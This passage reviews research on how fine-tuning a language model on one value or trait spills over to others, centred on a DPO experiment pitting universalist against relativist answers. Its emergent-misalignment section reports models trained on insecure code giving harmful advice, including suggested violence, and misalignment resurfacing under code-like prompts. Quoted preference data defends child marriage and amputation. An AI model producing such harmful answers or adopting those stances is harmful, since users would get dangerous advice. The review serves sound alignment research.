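A made-up example with three weights shows how spillover can work in both directions between two subjects. It is an illustration, not a fit to the margins observed in any experiment. Call the subjects Rights and Family, and let each have a margin, relativist minus universalist, that starts at zero. The margins respond to the weights as follows:

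- Rights = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Family = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Both subjects use the first weight, but only Rights uses the second and only Family uses the third. The lists each have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Training first moves Rights by −3, towards universalism. Gradient descent does this by changing the weights along the Rights direction, by −3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.8, −2.4, 0). The change in the first weight also moves Family by 0.6 × −1.8 = −1.08, although no training example was about Family. Training then moves Family by +2, towards relativism. This changes the weights by (1.2, 0, 1.6) and moves Rights back by +0.72.

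| Stage | Rights margin | Family margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After moving Rights by −3 | −3 | −1.08 |
| After then moving Family by +2 | −2.28 | +0.92 |

The second stage undoes about a quarter of the first. The first also hinders the second, since more than half of Family's movement in the second stage only reverses what it lost in the first. As in the two-weight network, some settings of the weights satisfy both objectives, with margins of exactly −3 and +2, but training in separate stages does not find them. Those settings use the private weights more and the shared weight less. Some methods for preventing forgetting remove the part of a new gradient that conflicts with an old one.

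The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so the kernel is symmetric. A training signal of a given strength on Rights changes answers on Family by the same amount as an equal signal on Family changes answers on Rights. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a model on Rights and another on Family, then measuring how much each copy's answers change on the subject it wasn't trained on.

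Spillover between two subjects can be unequal even when the kernel is symmetric, because some subjects move more easily than others. Suppose the Family direction were twice as long, (1.2, 0, 1.6). Moving Rights by 1 would then move Family by 0.72, but moving Family by 1 would move Rights by only 0.18, because Family needs a weaker signal to move the same distance. Unequal spillover, which some experiments on values and traits have found, therefore counts against the theory only if it remains after correcting for signal strength. Ren and Sutherland also saw effects that were not exactly symmetric in their digit network, and they attribute the difference to the A and G terms.

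### Bounds on spillover

Real subjects involve many questions, and each has its own gradient. Together, the gradients for one subject span a set of directions in the space of weights. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, compare two such sets by the angles between them. They measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the model's outputs on the old task's test inputs. If the kernel stays constant and there is one later task, their upper bound is:

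forgetting ≤ σ² × cos²θ × d²

Here σ is the most that the old outputs can change when the weights move a distance of 1, θ is the smallest angle between the two tasks' sets of directions, and d is how far the new task moves the weights. In the three-weight example, moving Rights gives 1² × 0.36² × 3² = 1.17, which is exactly the square of Family's shift of 1.08. If the model already gets the new task right, d is zero and it forgets nothing. Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers also depends on overlap between the tasks and error on the new one.

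An upper bound leaves open the possibility that little or no spillover occurs. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a lower bound for a model fine-tuned on a few examples. To remove the model's initial error on those examples, the weights must move at least a distance of roughly the size of that error divided by the model's greatest sensitivity on the examples. If the weights stay near their starting point, nearly all of this movement lies in the directions spanned by the examples' gradients, which the paper calls the fine-tuning tangent space.

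They then ask how much a move of length 1 in that space changes the model's outputs on another set of inputs. The smallest such change over all directions in the space, γ, is the tangent-space overlap. Spillover is half the average squared change in outputs on those inputs, and it is at least a constant times (γr/σ)², where σ is now the greatest sensitivity on the fine-tuning examples. If γ is above zero, the model cannot learn the new answers this way without changing its outputs on the other inputs.

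The proof requires squared-error loss, outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, and training that fits the examples while moving the weights only slightly. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, because more examples add more directions and γ depends on the direction that affects the other inputs least. A dataset of thousands of preference pairs could easily contain a direction with almost no effect elsewhere, which would make the guaranteed spillover nearly zero even if the actual spillover were large.

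Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with synthetic data, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover rose with overlap, but placing the other inputs further from the training inputs did not reduce spillover and sometimes increased it. A penalty on weight changes kept the weights closer to their starting point, but large overlap still produced large spillover. They say real language models need more detailed study.

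Both bounds use squared changes, so they don't show whether a change is harmful or helpful, or whether training on relativist answers in one subject will push another towards relativism. The direction of the push depends on the sign of the kernel, which is positive in the Rights and Family example but could be negative for other pairs of subjects.

Overlap may also vary with model size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measured the cosine similarity (the dot product adjusted for length) between gradients from ordinary text and gradients from a task inserted into the training data. In the neurons it examined, the similarity averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost zero in one with a billion. Two sets of moral questions presumably have more in common than ordinary text and an inserted task, so increasing model size may reduce their overlap less.

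### Small steps and a stable kernel

All these formulas describe small changes to the weights. Ren and Sutherland's formula applies to a whole training run only if the kernel also stays fairly stable. They need this only in a weak sense, that an input that strongly affects some inputs and weakly affects others continues to do so. In their digit network, the ranking of these effects settled after the first few dozen passes through the data. Computing the full kernel of a language model would have taken too much computation, so they inferred its strength from changes in log-probabilities, which is a less direct check.

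Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how well a first-order model can predict forgetting. They taught language models a set of facts and then trained them on others, using LoRA and plain gradient descent on small batches. They made small changes to the weights in chosen directions and measured the effect on the margin of each fact in the first set, defined as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. These measurements predicted the effects of new small changes very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

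But Su and Zhang failed in five attempts to predict which facts the models would forget. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the first-order model. They were more successful at setting an upper limit on the chance that a fact's margin would fall almost to zero. The limit held in all 112 test conditions when they restricted it to facts whose sensitivity to weight changes stayed stable enough, relative to their margin, during training. A simpler version that ignored changes in sensitivity failed in 14 of them.

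The optimiser matters too. Under plain gradient descent, the margins changed in proportion to the size of the weight change throughout the run. Under Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, they did so only for about the first ten steps. Adam rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the weights no longer move along −g₂. This scaling depends on the training data, so the effect of Rights on Family need not equal the effect of Family on Rights, even if the kernel stays constant.

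## What did the universalism–relativism experiment find?

The experiment trained a small language model in two successive rounds, to favour universal human rights in one domain and local culture in another. Each round shifted the model's preferences in all four domains tested, and the second round undid between 7% and 23% of the first round's effect. The model never came close to changing which kind of answer it preferred.

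Kaustav Tamuly described the experiment in *The Neural Tangent Kernel of Alignment*, a short Hugging Face community article dated 25 December 2025. Tamuly wanted to know whether Ren and Sutherland's account of how the effects of a training step spread through the neural tangent kernel also applies to values.

### Two answers to every question

Each item in the data pairs a universalist answer with a relativist one. On child marriage, the universalist answer is that it violates children's rights in any culture because children cannot meaningfully consent. The relativist answer is that the age of marriage is "culturally constructed" and that marrying early can bring economic security. On amputation as a punishment, the universalist answer is that it amounts to torture and that the right to physical integrity overrides local law. The relativist answer is that such sentences deter crime within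 a religious legal code and may count as justice there.

The questions fall into four domains: Family, Justice, Rights and Econ/Bio. Child marriage belongs to Family and amputation to Justice. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B, which Ren and Sutherland had also used.

Tamuly trained the model with DPO in two phases. Phase 1 rewarded one stance in one domain, and phase 2 created a cross-domain conflict by rewarding the opposite stance in a different domain. Tamuly recorded the margin (relativist minus universalist) in every domain before training and after each phase. A negative change in this margin is a shift towards universalism.

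### The three setups

Tamuly ran three versions of the experiment, each from the same starting model.

| Setup | Domain | Training | Starting margin | Change in phase 1 | Change in phase 2 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rights | Universalist, phase 1 | −37.42 | −3.04 | +0.55 | −2.49 |
| A | Family | Relativist, phase 2 | −56.02 | −1.58 | +1.96 | +0.38 |
| A | Justice | None | −34.99 | −1.42 | +0.63 | −0.79 |
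| A | Econ/Bio | None | −43.22 | −1.45 | +0.67 | −0.78 |
| B | Justice | Universalist, phase 1 | −34.99 | −1.48 | +0.34 | −1.14 |
| B | Econ/Bio | Relativist, phase 2 | −43.22 | −0.59 | +1.64 | +1.04 |
| B | Rights | None | −37.42 | −0.55 | +0.55 | 0.00 |
| B | Family | None | −56.02 | −0.61 | +0.60 | −0.01 |
| C | Family | Relativist, phase 1 | −56.02 | +0.88 | −0.06 | +0.82 |
| C | Justice | Universalist, phase 2 | −34.99 | +0.31 | −1.46 | −1.15 |
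| C | Rights | None | −37.42 | +0.31 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| C | Econ/Bio | None | −43.22 | +0.32 | −0.43 | −0.11 |

In Setup A, training Rights towards universalism moved Rights by −3.04. It also moved Family by −1.58, before any training on Family examples. Training Family towards relativism then moved Family by +1.96 and moved Rights back by +0.55, undoing 18% of its earlier shift. Justice lost 23% of its earlier shift in Setup B, and Family lost 7% in Setup C.

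The first phase also interfered with the second. Family gained 1.96 in phase 2 of Setup A, but 1.58 of that only recovered what it had lost in phase 1, leaving a net gain of 0.38. When Tamuly trained Family by itself, in the first phase of Setup C, it ended at −55.15. In Setup A it ended at −55.64, which is less relativist, even though its own training had moved it further.

Even so, in all three setups, both trained domains finished further in the intended direction than they started. The model partly satisfied both objectives, although interference reduced the gains.

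The next table gives the spillover as a share of the shift in the domain that Tamuly was training in that phase.

| Phase | Domain in training | Its shift | Shift in domains without training so far | Shift in the domain from phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, phase 1 | Rights | −3.04 | 47–52% | – |
| B, phase 1 | Justice | −1.48 | 37–41% | – |
| C, phase 1 | Family | +0.88 | 35–36% | – |
| A, phase 2 | Family | +1.96 | 32–34% | 28% |
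| B, phase 2 | Econ/Bio | +1.64 | 34–37% | 21% |
| C, phase 2 | Justice | −1.46 | 27–29% | 4% |

These shares may understate how well the training generalised. Tamuly doesn't report whether the margins in a trained domain come from the training questions or from new ones. If they come from the training questions, part of the trained shift is memorisation.

### The domain from phase 1 moved least

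In every setup, phase 2 moved the domain from phase 1 less than it moved either of the untouched domains, as the last column of the table shows. Tamuly does not discuss this pattern.

Setup C is the most striking case, with Setup B as the comparison. Both setups trained Justice towards universalism, and Justice moved by almost the same amount, −1.48 in B and −1.46 in C. Family moved by −0.61 in B, where it had received no training, but by only −0.06 in C, where it had just been trained towards relativism. Rights and Econ/Bio also moved less in C, but only by about a quarter.

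If the effect is real, training in a domain partly protects it from later training elsewhere. A fixed kernel would not produce this effect, because earlier training would not change later spillover. A general pull back towards the starting model would not produce it either, because that should move the domain from phase 1 the most.

Noise could also explain this pattern. If each of the three domains outside the current training were equally likely to move least, the phase 1 domain would move least in all three setups one time in 27. That is weak evidence for a pattern that nobody predicted. Tamuly reports no repeat runs or error bars.

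Tamuly trained two domains in the same direction twice, which is the closest the experiment comes to repeated runs. The two results for Justice differ by only 0.02, but Family moved by +0.88 when its relativist training came first and by +1.96 when it came second. Chance, a change of settings or an effect of the earlier training could each explain the gap, and the article doesn't give the number of training steps or the step size. Until someone repeats the runs, differences of a few tenths between domains are hard to interpret.

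### Partial interference, not catastrophic forgetting

The margins stayed between about −35 and −58 throughout. At −35, the universalist answer is more than a thousand trillion times as probable as the relativist one. The family domain's margin rose by 1.96 from −57.60, about a thirtieth of the way to zero. The margins are presumably averages over many questions, so a few individual pairs may have changed sign, but no domain's margin came close to doing so.

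Losing 7% to 23% of a small shift is partial interference, not catastrophic forgetting. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting catastrophic forgetting. The model already preferred universalist answers, so phase 1 in Setups A and B only strengthened an existing preference. Phase 1 in Setup C opposed the model's preference but left it almost intact. Phase 1 therefore never created a new preference that phase 2 could have destroyed.

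DPO often leaves the order of two answers unchanged. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tracked pairs of answers during DPO training. In Pythia 2.8B, a somewhat larger model than Tamuly's, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the model performed best on unseen data. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

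Chen and colleagues also prove how far the loss on a pair must fall before the chosen answer becomes the more probable one:

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Here c is the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen answer in the reference model. Tamuly does not report β, so the figures here assume 0.1, a common choice. If the reference is the model from the end of phase 1, a typical Family pair in Setup A has c = 57.6. Its loss starts at 0.693 and would have to fall to about 0.003 before the model preferred the chosen answer. A shift of 1.96 lowers it only to 0.600. DPO can therefore reduce its loss noticeably without changing which answer the model prefers.

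The large starting margins are not reliable evidence of the model's values either. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, and Tamuly reports no control for length. If tokens had an average log-probability of −2 and the relativist answers were 20 tokens longer, the extra length alone would give a margin of −40. Chen and colleagues report results with and without a length adjustment, but caution that the adjusted version may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to generate text from it.

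### What the model would write

Tamuly measured only the probabilities of prepared answers and reports no text that the model wrote. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found that measurements of probabilities and of written text can disagree on this subject. They gave eleven models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of expression. The models rated each restriction from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the ratings from token probabilities where they could. The models also wrote a paragraph about each restriction, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale.

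The two sets of scores differed considerably for some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and agreed closely for others, including Qwen 2.5 72B. Samway and colleagues also asked four people to judge 20 of the scenarios. No model's ratings differed significantly from the people's, but the paragraphs written by nine of the eleven models did, and most of those nine models endorsed restrictions more than the people had. This comparison is preliminary because it used so few people and scenarios.

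In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values, such as how important family is, and then had them rate what a character might do in an everyday situation. In one situation, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The values a model expressed usually correlated only weakly with its ratings of the actions (0.1 to 0.3). For smaller models, the correlation was often insignificant or negative.

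When Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts, the most stable method was the one closest to Tamuly's, which uses the probability of a complete answer. They used short survey options as answers, though, so their figures may not apply to paragraphs of argument. A stable measurement can also predict behaviour poorly.

### Is relativism harder to learn?

Tamuly concludes that the model learned universalism more easily than relativism, probably because it already leaned towards universalism. The evidence is that universalist training moved Rights by about −3.0 in Setup A, while relativist training moved Family by only about +0.9 in Setup C. But these two results differ in domain as well as direction, and Tamuly never trained any domain in both directions.

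The other results do not support the claim. The three universalist shifts were 3.04, 1.48 and 1.46 in size, and the three relativist shifts 1.96, 1.64 and 0.88. Both relativist shifts in phase 2 were larger than two of the three universalist shifts. Without Rights, the universalist shifts average 1.47 and the relativist shifts 1.49. The margin in Rights may simply move easily, or Rights may have more training examples.

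The DPO loss also gives little reason to expect a difference. At the start of training, swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the gradient but doesn't change its size, because the loss is measured relative to the reference model and does not depend on which answer that model prefers. The first small step towards relativism should therefore move the margin as far as a first step towards universalism would. A difference could emerge later as the gradients change, but with β = 0.1, a shift of 3 in the margin weakens the training signal by only about 15%.

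One could easily test this claim by training two copies of the model on the same questions with the same settings, one toward universalism and the other toward relativism. If universalism is easier to learn, the margin should move further in the copy trained toward it, in most domains and most repeat runs.

### Debiasing one group helped the others

Tamuly ran a companion experiment in which the objectives did not conflict. It used BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in model-written text, and covered gender, race, profession, political ideology and religious ideology. A reasoning model wrote a neutral and a stereotyped completion for each prompt. Tamuly then used DPO to train a separate model in each domain, with the neutral completion as the chosen response, and tested every model in all five domains. The table shows the increase in preference for the neutral completion.

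| Tested on | Trained on gender | Trained on race | Trained on profession | Trained on political ideology | Trained on religious ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +1.29 | +0.74 | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Race | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.35 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Profession | +0.41 | +0.53 | +1.07 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Political ideology | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.36 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Religious ideology | +0.24 | +0.48 | +0.44 | +0.47 | +0.79 |

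All 20 spillovers from one domain to another were positive. On average, preference for the neutral completion rose by 1.00 in the trained domain and by 0.36 in the others. Tamuly points out that related domains affected one another more, and the averages support this: spillover was 0.50 among gender, race and profession, 0.44 between the two ideologies, and 0.28 between these two groups of domains. But there were exceptions, such as training on race, which raised the preference in religious ideology by 0.48, about as much as training on political ideology did (0.47).

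An average improvement can hide worse results in some categories. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, such as age and religion. Overall accuracy rose for all three models. But all three became significantly worse at questions about physical appearance that gave too little information to answer, where "unknown" was correct. On the same kind of question, Llama 3.1 8B also became worse for sexual orientation and disability. Tamuly reports one number for each pair of domains, so the BOLD results could contain a similar split that the table doesn't show.

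### A shared feature or shared wording?

Tamuly takes the spillover in the main experiment as a sign that the model represents universalism as a "shared feature vector", a single direction inside the network that serves all four domains. If so, changing the model's stance in one domain would always disturb its stance in the others.

The results are consistent with some shared direction, since the domains not being trained moved by similar amounts within each phase. Training Justice in Setup B, for example, moved the other three by −0.55, −0.61 and −0.59. The bias results varied much more by subject. Training on gender moved race almost three times as far as it moved political ideology.

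The first phases each started from the same model and trained a different domain, so they also allow a rough test of whether the kernel is symmetric, as the theory requires. If it is, multiplying the sizes of the shifts around a loop of three domains should give the same product in both directions, even if training was stronger in some domains than in others. Training Rights moved Family by 1.58, training Family moved Justice by 0.31, and training Justice moved Rights by 0.55, which gives a product of 0.269. The other direction gives 1.42 × 0.61 × 0.31, which is also 0.269. But the products would also match if each phase moved every other domain by the same amount for some unrelated reason, so the agreement doesn't show that the kernel explains the spillover.

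It is less clear that the shared direction represents a moral stance, because it could represent vocabulary. Both of the universalist answers that Tamuly quotes contain the words "universal" and "right", and neither of the relativist answers does. Training that makes those words more probable in one domain would probably do the same in the others. Ren and Sutherland found that answers written by ChatGPT influenced one another whatever they meant, so a common author could have a similar effect. The direction could also represent length. If relativist answers were usually longer, the model could have learned to favour longer answers in one phase and shorter answers in the other.

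Better controls could help distinguish between these explanations. Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrased versions of each answer, answers to other questions, and the words of the chosen answer in random order. A similar test here could include relativist answers without the usual vocabulary, pairs of equal length, and pairs on subjects unrelated to values. If the effect comes from a shared moral stance, it should also appear in the reworded answers but not in the unrelated pairs.

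Researchers can also look for the direction inside the model. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) did this for social bias in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* To find a gender direction, they ran contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is" through a model and recorded the activations, the numbers that its last layer computes. They subtracted one phrase's activations from the other's and found the main direction along which these differences varied. They could then remove that direction from the activations as the model ran. For universalism, a researcher could extract a direction from the Rights answers and test whether removing it eliminates the spillover into Family.

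Finding a direction does not guarantee that it controls the behaviour. When Chand and colleagues removed a bias direction from one layer, the model's preference for stereotypes about the targeted group fell in only 35% of runs. When they removed it from five layers, the preference fell in 42.5%. They tested four debiasing methods in all, none of them DPO. Across the four, a combined score for bias and coherence worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests on groups they had not targeted.

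Even if the shared direction were confirmed, it would not justify Tamuly's stronger conclusion that interference between domains is unavoidable. The experiment tested only training on one domain after the other. Training on a mix of examples from both can lead a network to rely more on what distinguishes the domains and less on what they share.

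## Do other experiments on values and traits show the same spread?

Other experiments have found that training a model on one value or trait changes others. These side effects are usually smaller than the intended change and vary from trait to trait, and some occur whatever the model is trained on. Most of the evidence suggests that different values share several directions rather than one.

### Twenty-four traits

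Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, appetite for risk and claiming to be sentient. They raised one trait at a time and then measured all 24. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

Hunter and colleagues used four methods, two of which don't change the model's weights. One is a system prompt (a standing instruction) that describes the trait, and the other is a prompt with eight example answers. The other two train the model, either by SFT on 50 example answers or by reinforcement learning that rewards the trait. They ran each combination once and excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait barely changed.

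Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. Hunter and colleagues converted the grades to log-odds and divided them by the usual variation in that trait. On a log-odds scale, changes near 0 or 100 count for more, so a rise from 90 to 97 is larger (1.2) than a rise from 50 to 70 (0.8).

In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as far as the target trait, ignoring direction. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. System prompts and examples caused spillover without changing any weights, so training can't be its only source. Some traits may already be linked in the model, or the example answers may display several traits at once. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait.

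In the first phases of the universalism–relativism experiment, spillover was 35% to 52% of the trained shift. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.27 because the units differ. Tamuly measured the log-probabilities of prepared answers, while Hunter and colleagues used graded, rescaled answers that the models wrote. Tamuly also tested one stance across four subjects, which should have more in common than 24 different traits. The two results are alike only in showing substantial spillover that is smaller than the intended change.

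Spillover from SFT followed a similar pattern in all three models. Spillover in one model was best predicted by the same SFT runs in the other two, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean an identical order). System prompts on the same model predicted it less well (0.58), and reinforcement learning even less well (0.42).

The models all trained on the same example answers, so their agreement may partly reflect the data. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other models' answers, which were not designed to display any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for those from GPT-4.1-mini, but no better than chance for those from Nemotron.

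### Drift

Some of the change did not depend on which trait Hunter and colleagues trained. They call this drift and measure it for each trait as the average change across all runs that targeted other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, SFT on other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Using the average of the other runs to predict each run's spillover gave a correlation of 0.58 with the actual spillover.

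As a check, they trained each model on three neutral datasets, built in the same way but not aimed at any trait. This training shifted Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as far as typical spillover did. Across models and traits, the neutral shifts correlated with drift at 0.46, so some drift seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

In Qwen3.5-9B, drift was mostly back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, its correlation with the difference between the base model and the assistant was 0.88. This may mean that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the character that developers gave the model after pretraining.

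In the universalism–relativism results, the domains moved in whichever direction Tamuly was training. Drift would always have moved them the same way, so it cannot explain the results alone. But it could have changed the size of the shifts, and Tamuly included no neutral training to measure drift.

### Is spillover symmetric?

If the kernel is symmetric, the effect of training trait A on trait B should help predict the effect of training B on A. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 for SFT, but 0.56 for reinforcement learning. With SFT, for example, training honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

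Drift can produce this asymmetry even if the kernel is symmetric. Suppose training either of two traits raises the other by 0.3, and drift adds 0.7 to the first trait and subtracts 1.0 from the second. Training the second trait then raises the first by 1.0, but training the first lowers the second by 0.7.

Unequal training strength can also hide symmetry. The SFT runs used a fixed number of examples, regardless of how easily the trait changed. The reinforcement learning runs could stop early once the reward was high enough, which may have made their training strengths more equal. This might partly explain why reinforcement learning gave a better result, although Hunter and colleagues did not test it. The poor SFT result therefore does not refute the kernel theory.

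### Reversing and chaining a value ranking

If a model stores a value preference as a direction in its weights, reversing that direction should reverse the preference. *Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) tested this with 12,000 dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against one another in pairs. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. The model answers with a single letter, A or B.

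Agarwal and Choudhury used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to favour one value of a pair over the other. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning chose the trained value in more than 98% of the machine-written test dilemmas and more than 90% of a small set written by people. Subtracting the original weights from the trained weights gives a task vector. Subtracting this vector from the original model made it produce garbage.

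This probably happened because training had also taught the models how to answer in the required format, so reversing everything reversed that too. Agarwal and Choudhury used a second pair of values to separate the two parts. Suppose a task vector has only three numbers: answer format, honesty over justice, and justice over autonomy.

- Training honesty over justice gives (3, 2, 0). Reversing all of it gives (−3, −2, 0), which ruins the format.
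- Training one model to put justice over autonomy and another to put autonomy over justice gives (3, 0, 2) and (3, 0, −2). The preferences cancel in the average, (3, 0, 0), which leaves only the format.
- Removing the format from the first vector leaves (0, 2, 0). Subtracting this from the format vector gives (3, −2, 0), a model that answers properly and puts justice over honesty.

This worked well with the real models. In five languages, the reversed 3-billion-parameter models were at least 97% as accurate as models trained directly on the opposite ranking, except for one pair of values in Hindi (85%). For the smaller model, the figure was at least 80%. Agarwal and Choudhury chose how much of each vector to use by trying many combinations on dilemmas labelled with the desired answers, so the method still needed some data on the new ranking.

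Agarwal and Choudhury combined the vector for ranking honesty over justice with the vector for ranking justice over autonomy. A model with consistent rankings would then put honesty over autonomy, but the combined model answered dilemmas between those two values almost at random.

A model with a single scale of values would have passed this test. Training it to rank honesty over justice would raise honesty's score and lower justice's, a change of (1, −1, 0) in the scores for honesty, justice and autonomy. Training it to rank justice over autonomy would add (0, 1, −1). The sum is (1, 0, −1), which puts honesty over autonomy. If the three scores were independent, the two changes would be 120° apart. Agarwal and Choudhury found that the actual vectors were nearly at right angles, as unrelated changes to millions of weights usually are. The models seem to have learned each ranking as a separate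 preference.

### Emergent misalignment

The effects of training can spread much further than from one value to another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical and financial advice.

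Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment combines generalisation with catastrophic forgetting. The model may extend its bad behaviour to new subjects and also lose some of the good behaviour it learned after pretraining. Forgetting alone should make the model's answers more like those of the pretrained model, but when the researchers compared how harmless the two models' answers were, question by question, the correlation was only about 0.3.

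They also found signs of generalisation. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts tended to be more alike where the two sets of activations had overlapped more before training. This fits the idea that shared features carry a change from one subject to another.

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, but this trend came mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size in eight other models, but the largest had 70 billion parameters.

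Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at regular points during training. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, they found the last point where the model was not yet significantly worse than its secure-code copy. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% or more by step 8 of 40 in both its runs. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the measured misalignment with little loss in task performance.

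For models trained on reckless medical advice, stopping early never prevented misalignment while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test, on average after only 39% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that bad medical advice is close in meaning to the test's questions about safety and harm, so some of this misalignment was hardly spillover.

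The late onset of misalignment in the coding runs is hard to explain with a fixed kernel, under which spillover should grow roughly in step with the trained change. But some misalignment may be present earlier in training, at levels too small to be statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein graded three answers to each of 240 prompts, which could easily miss a small shift in the probabilities. Measuring the margins between prepared answers throughout training would show whether the spread starts late or only becomes detectable late.

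### Does benign training reverse it?

Later training on correct answers can remove most emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers, even on topics other than code, was enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give reason to doubt how quick and lasting such reversals are. They set up a same-prompt conflict by collecting 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and training Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky training did not bring it back.

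Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky training could make the recovered model misaligned again. The difference in length had made the reversal look faster and more permanent than it was. Length could have distorted Tamuly's results in the same way.

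A reversal may also be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Misaligned answers almost vanished from the standard test. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request.

### Moral rewards after selfish ones

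*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested a direct reversal of values with reinforcement learning. The model, Gemma2-2b-it, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Tennant and colleagues rewarded the model with its own points for the first 500 episodes, and the model learned to defect. For the next 500, they switched to one of two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points, and the deontological reward was a penalty for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated. Against a cooperating opponent, defecting earns the model 4 points instead of 3 but lowers the combined total from 6 to 4, so the selfish and utilitarian rewards favour opposite answers to the same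 prompt.

The model unlearned its selfish strategy "to some extent". By the end of training, it cooperated less than models that had received moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes, which is unsurprising because it had half as much moral training. In later tests with new names for the moves, it played similarly to those models. These results are averages over five runs, so they are more reliable than most single-run evidence on values.

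The moral training also affected behaviour in four other games, though the models had not always learned a moral principle. The model trained only on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher combined score. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which was the best utilitarian strategy in the training game, rather than to maximise the combined score. Behaviour that carries over to new situations can therefore look like a shared value when it is a simpler habit.

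### Training on many cultures' norms

An older experiment comes closer to the conflict between universal and local norms. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on survey answers about subjects such as divorce and abortion. Each training sentence gave the view of a person in a named country. They used two sets of answers, one from the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries, and one from a Pew survey of 40 countries.

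They measured the model's views by comparing the log-probabilities of opposing endings, such as "right" and "wrong", which gives a margin like Tamuly's. After training on a random 80% of the World Values Survey data, the correlation between the model's scores and the national ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on country-topic pairs the model had not seen. Training on Pew data raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.82.

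Ramezani and Xu also tested the model on more widely shared norms, such as not killing people, using prompts that named no country. The correlation with English speakers' ratings of these norms fell from 0.80 to between 0.61 and 0.72, depending on the training data. Learning how norms differ between countries had made the model worse at judging norms in general, even though it could have used the country names to tell the two tasks apart.

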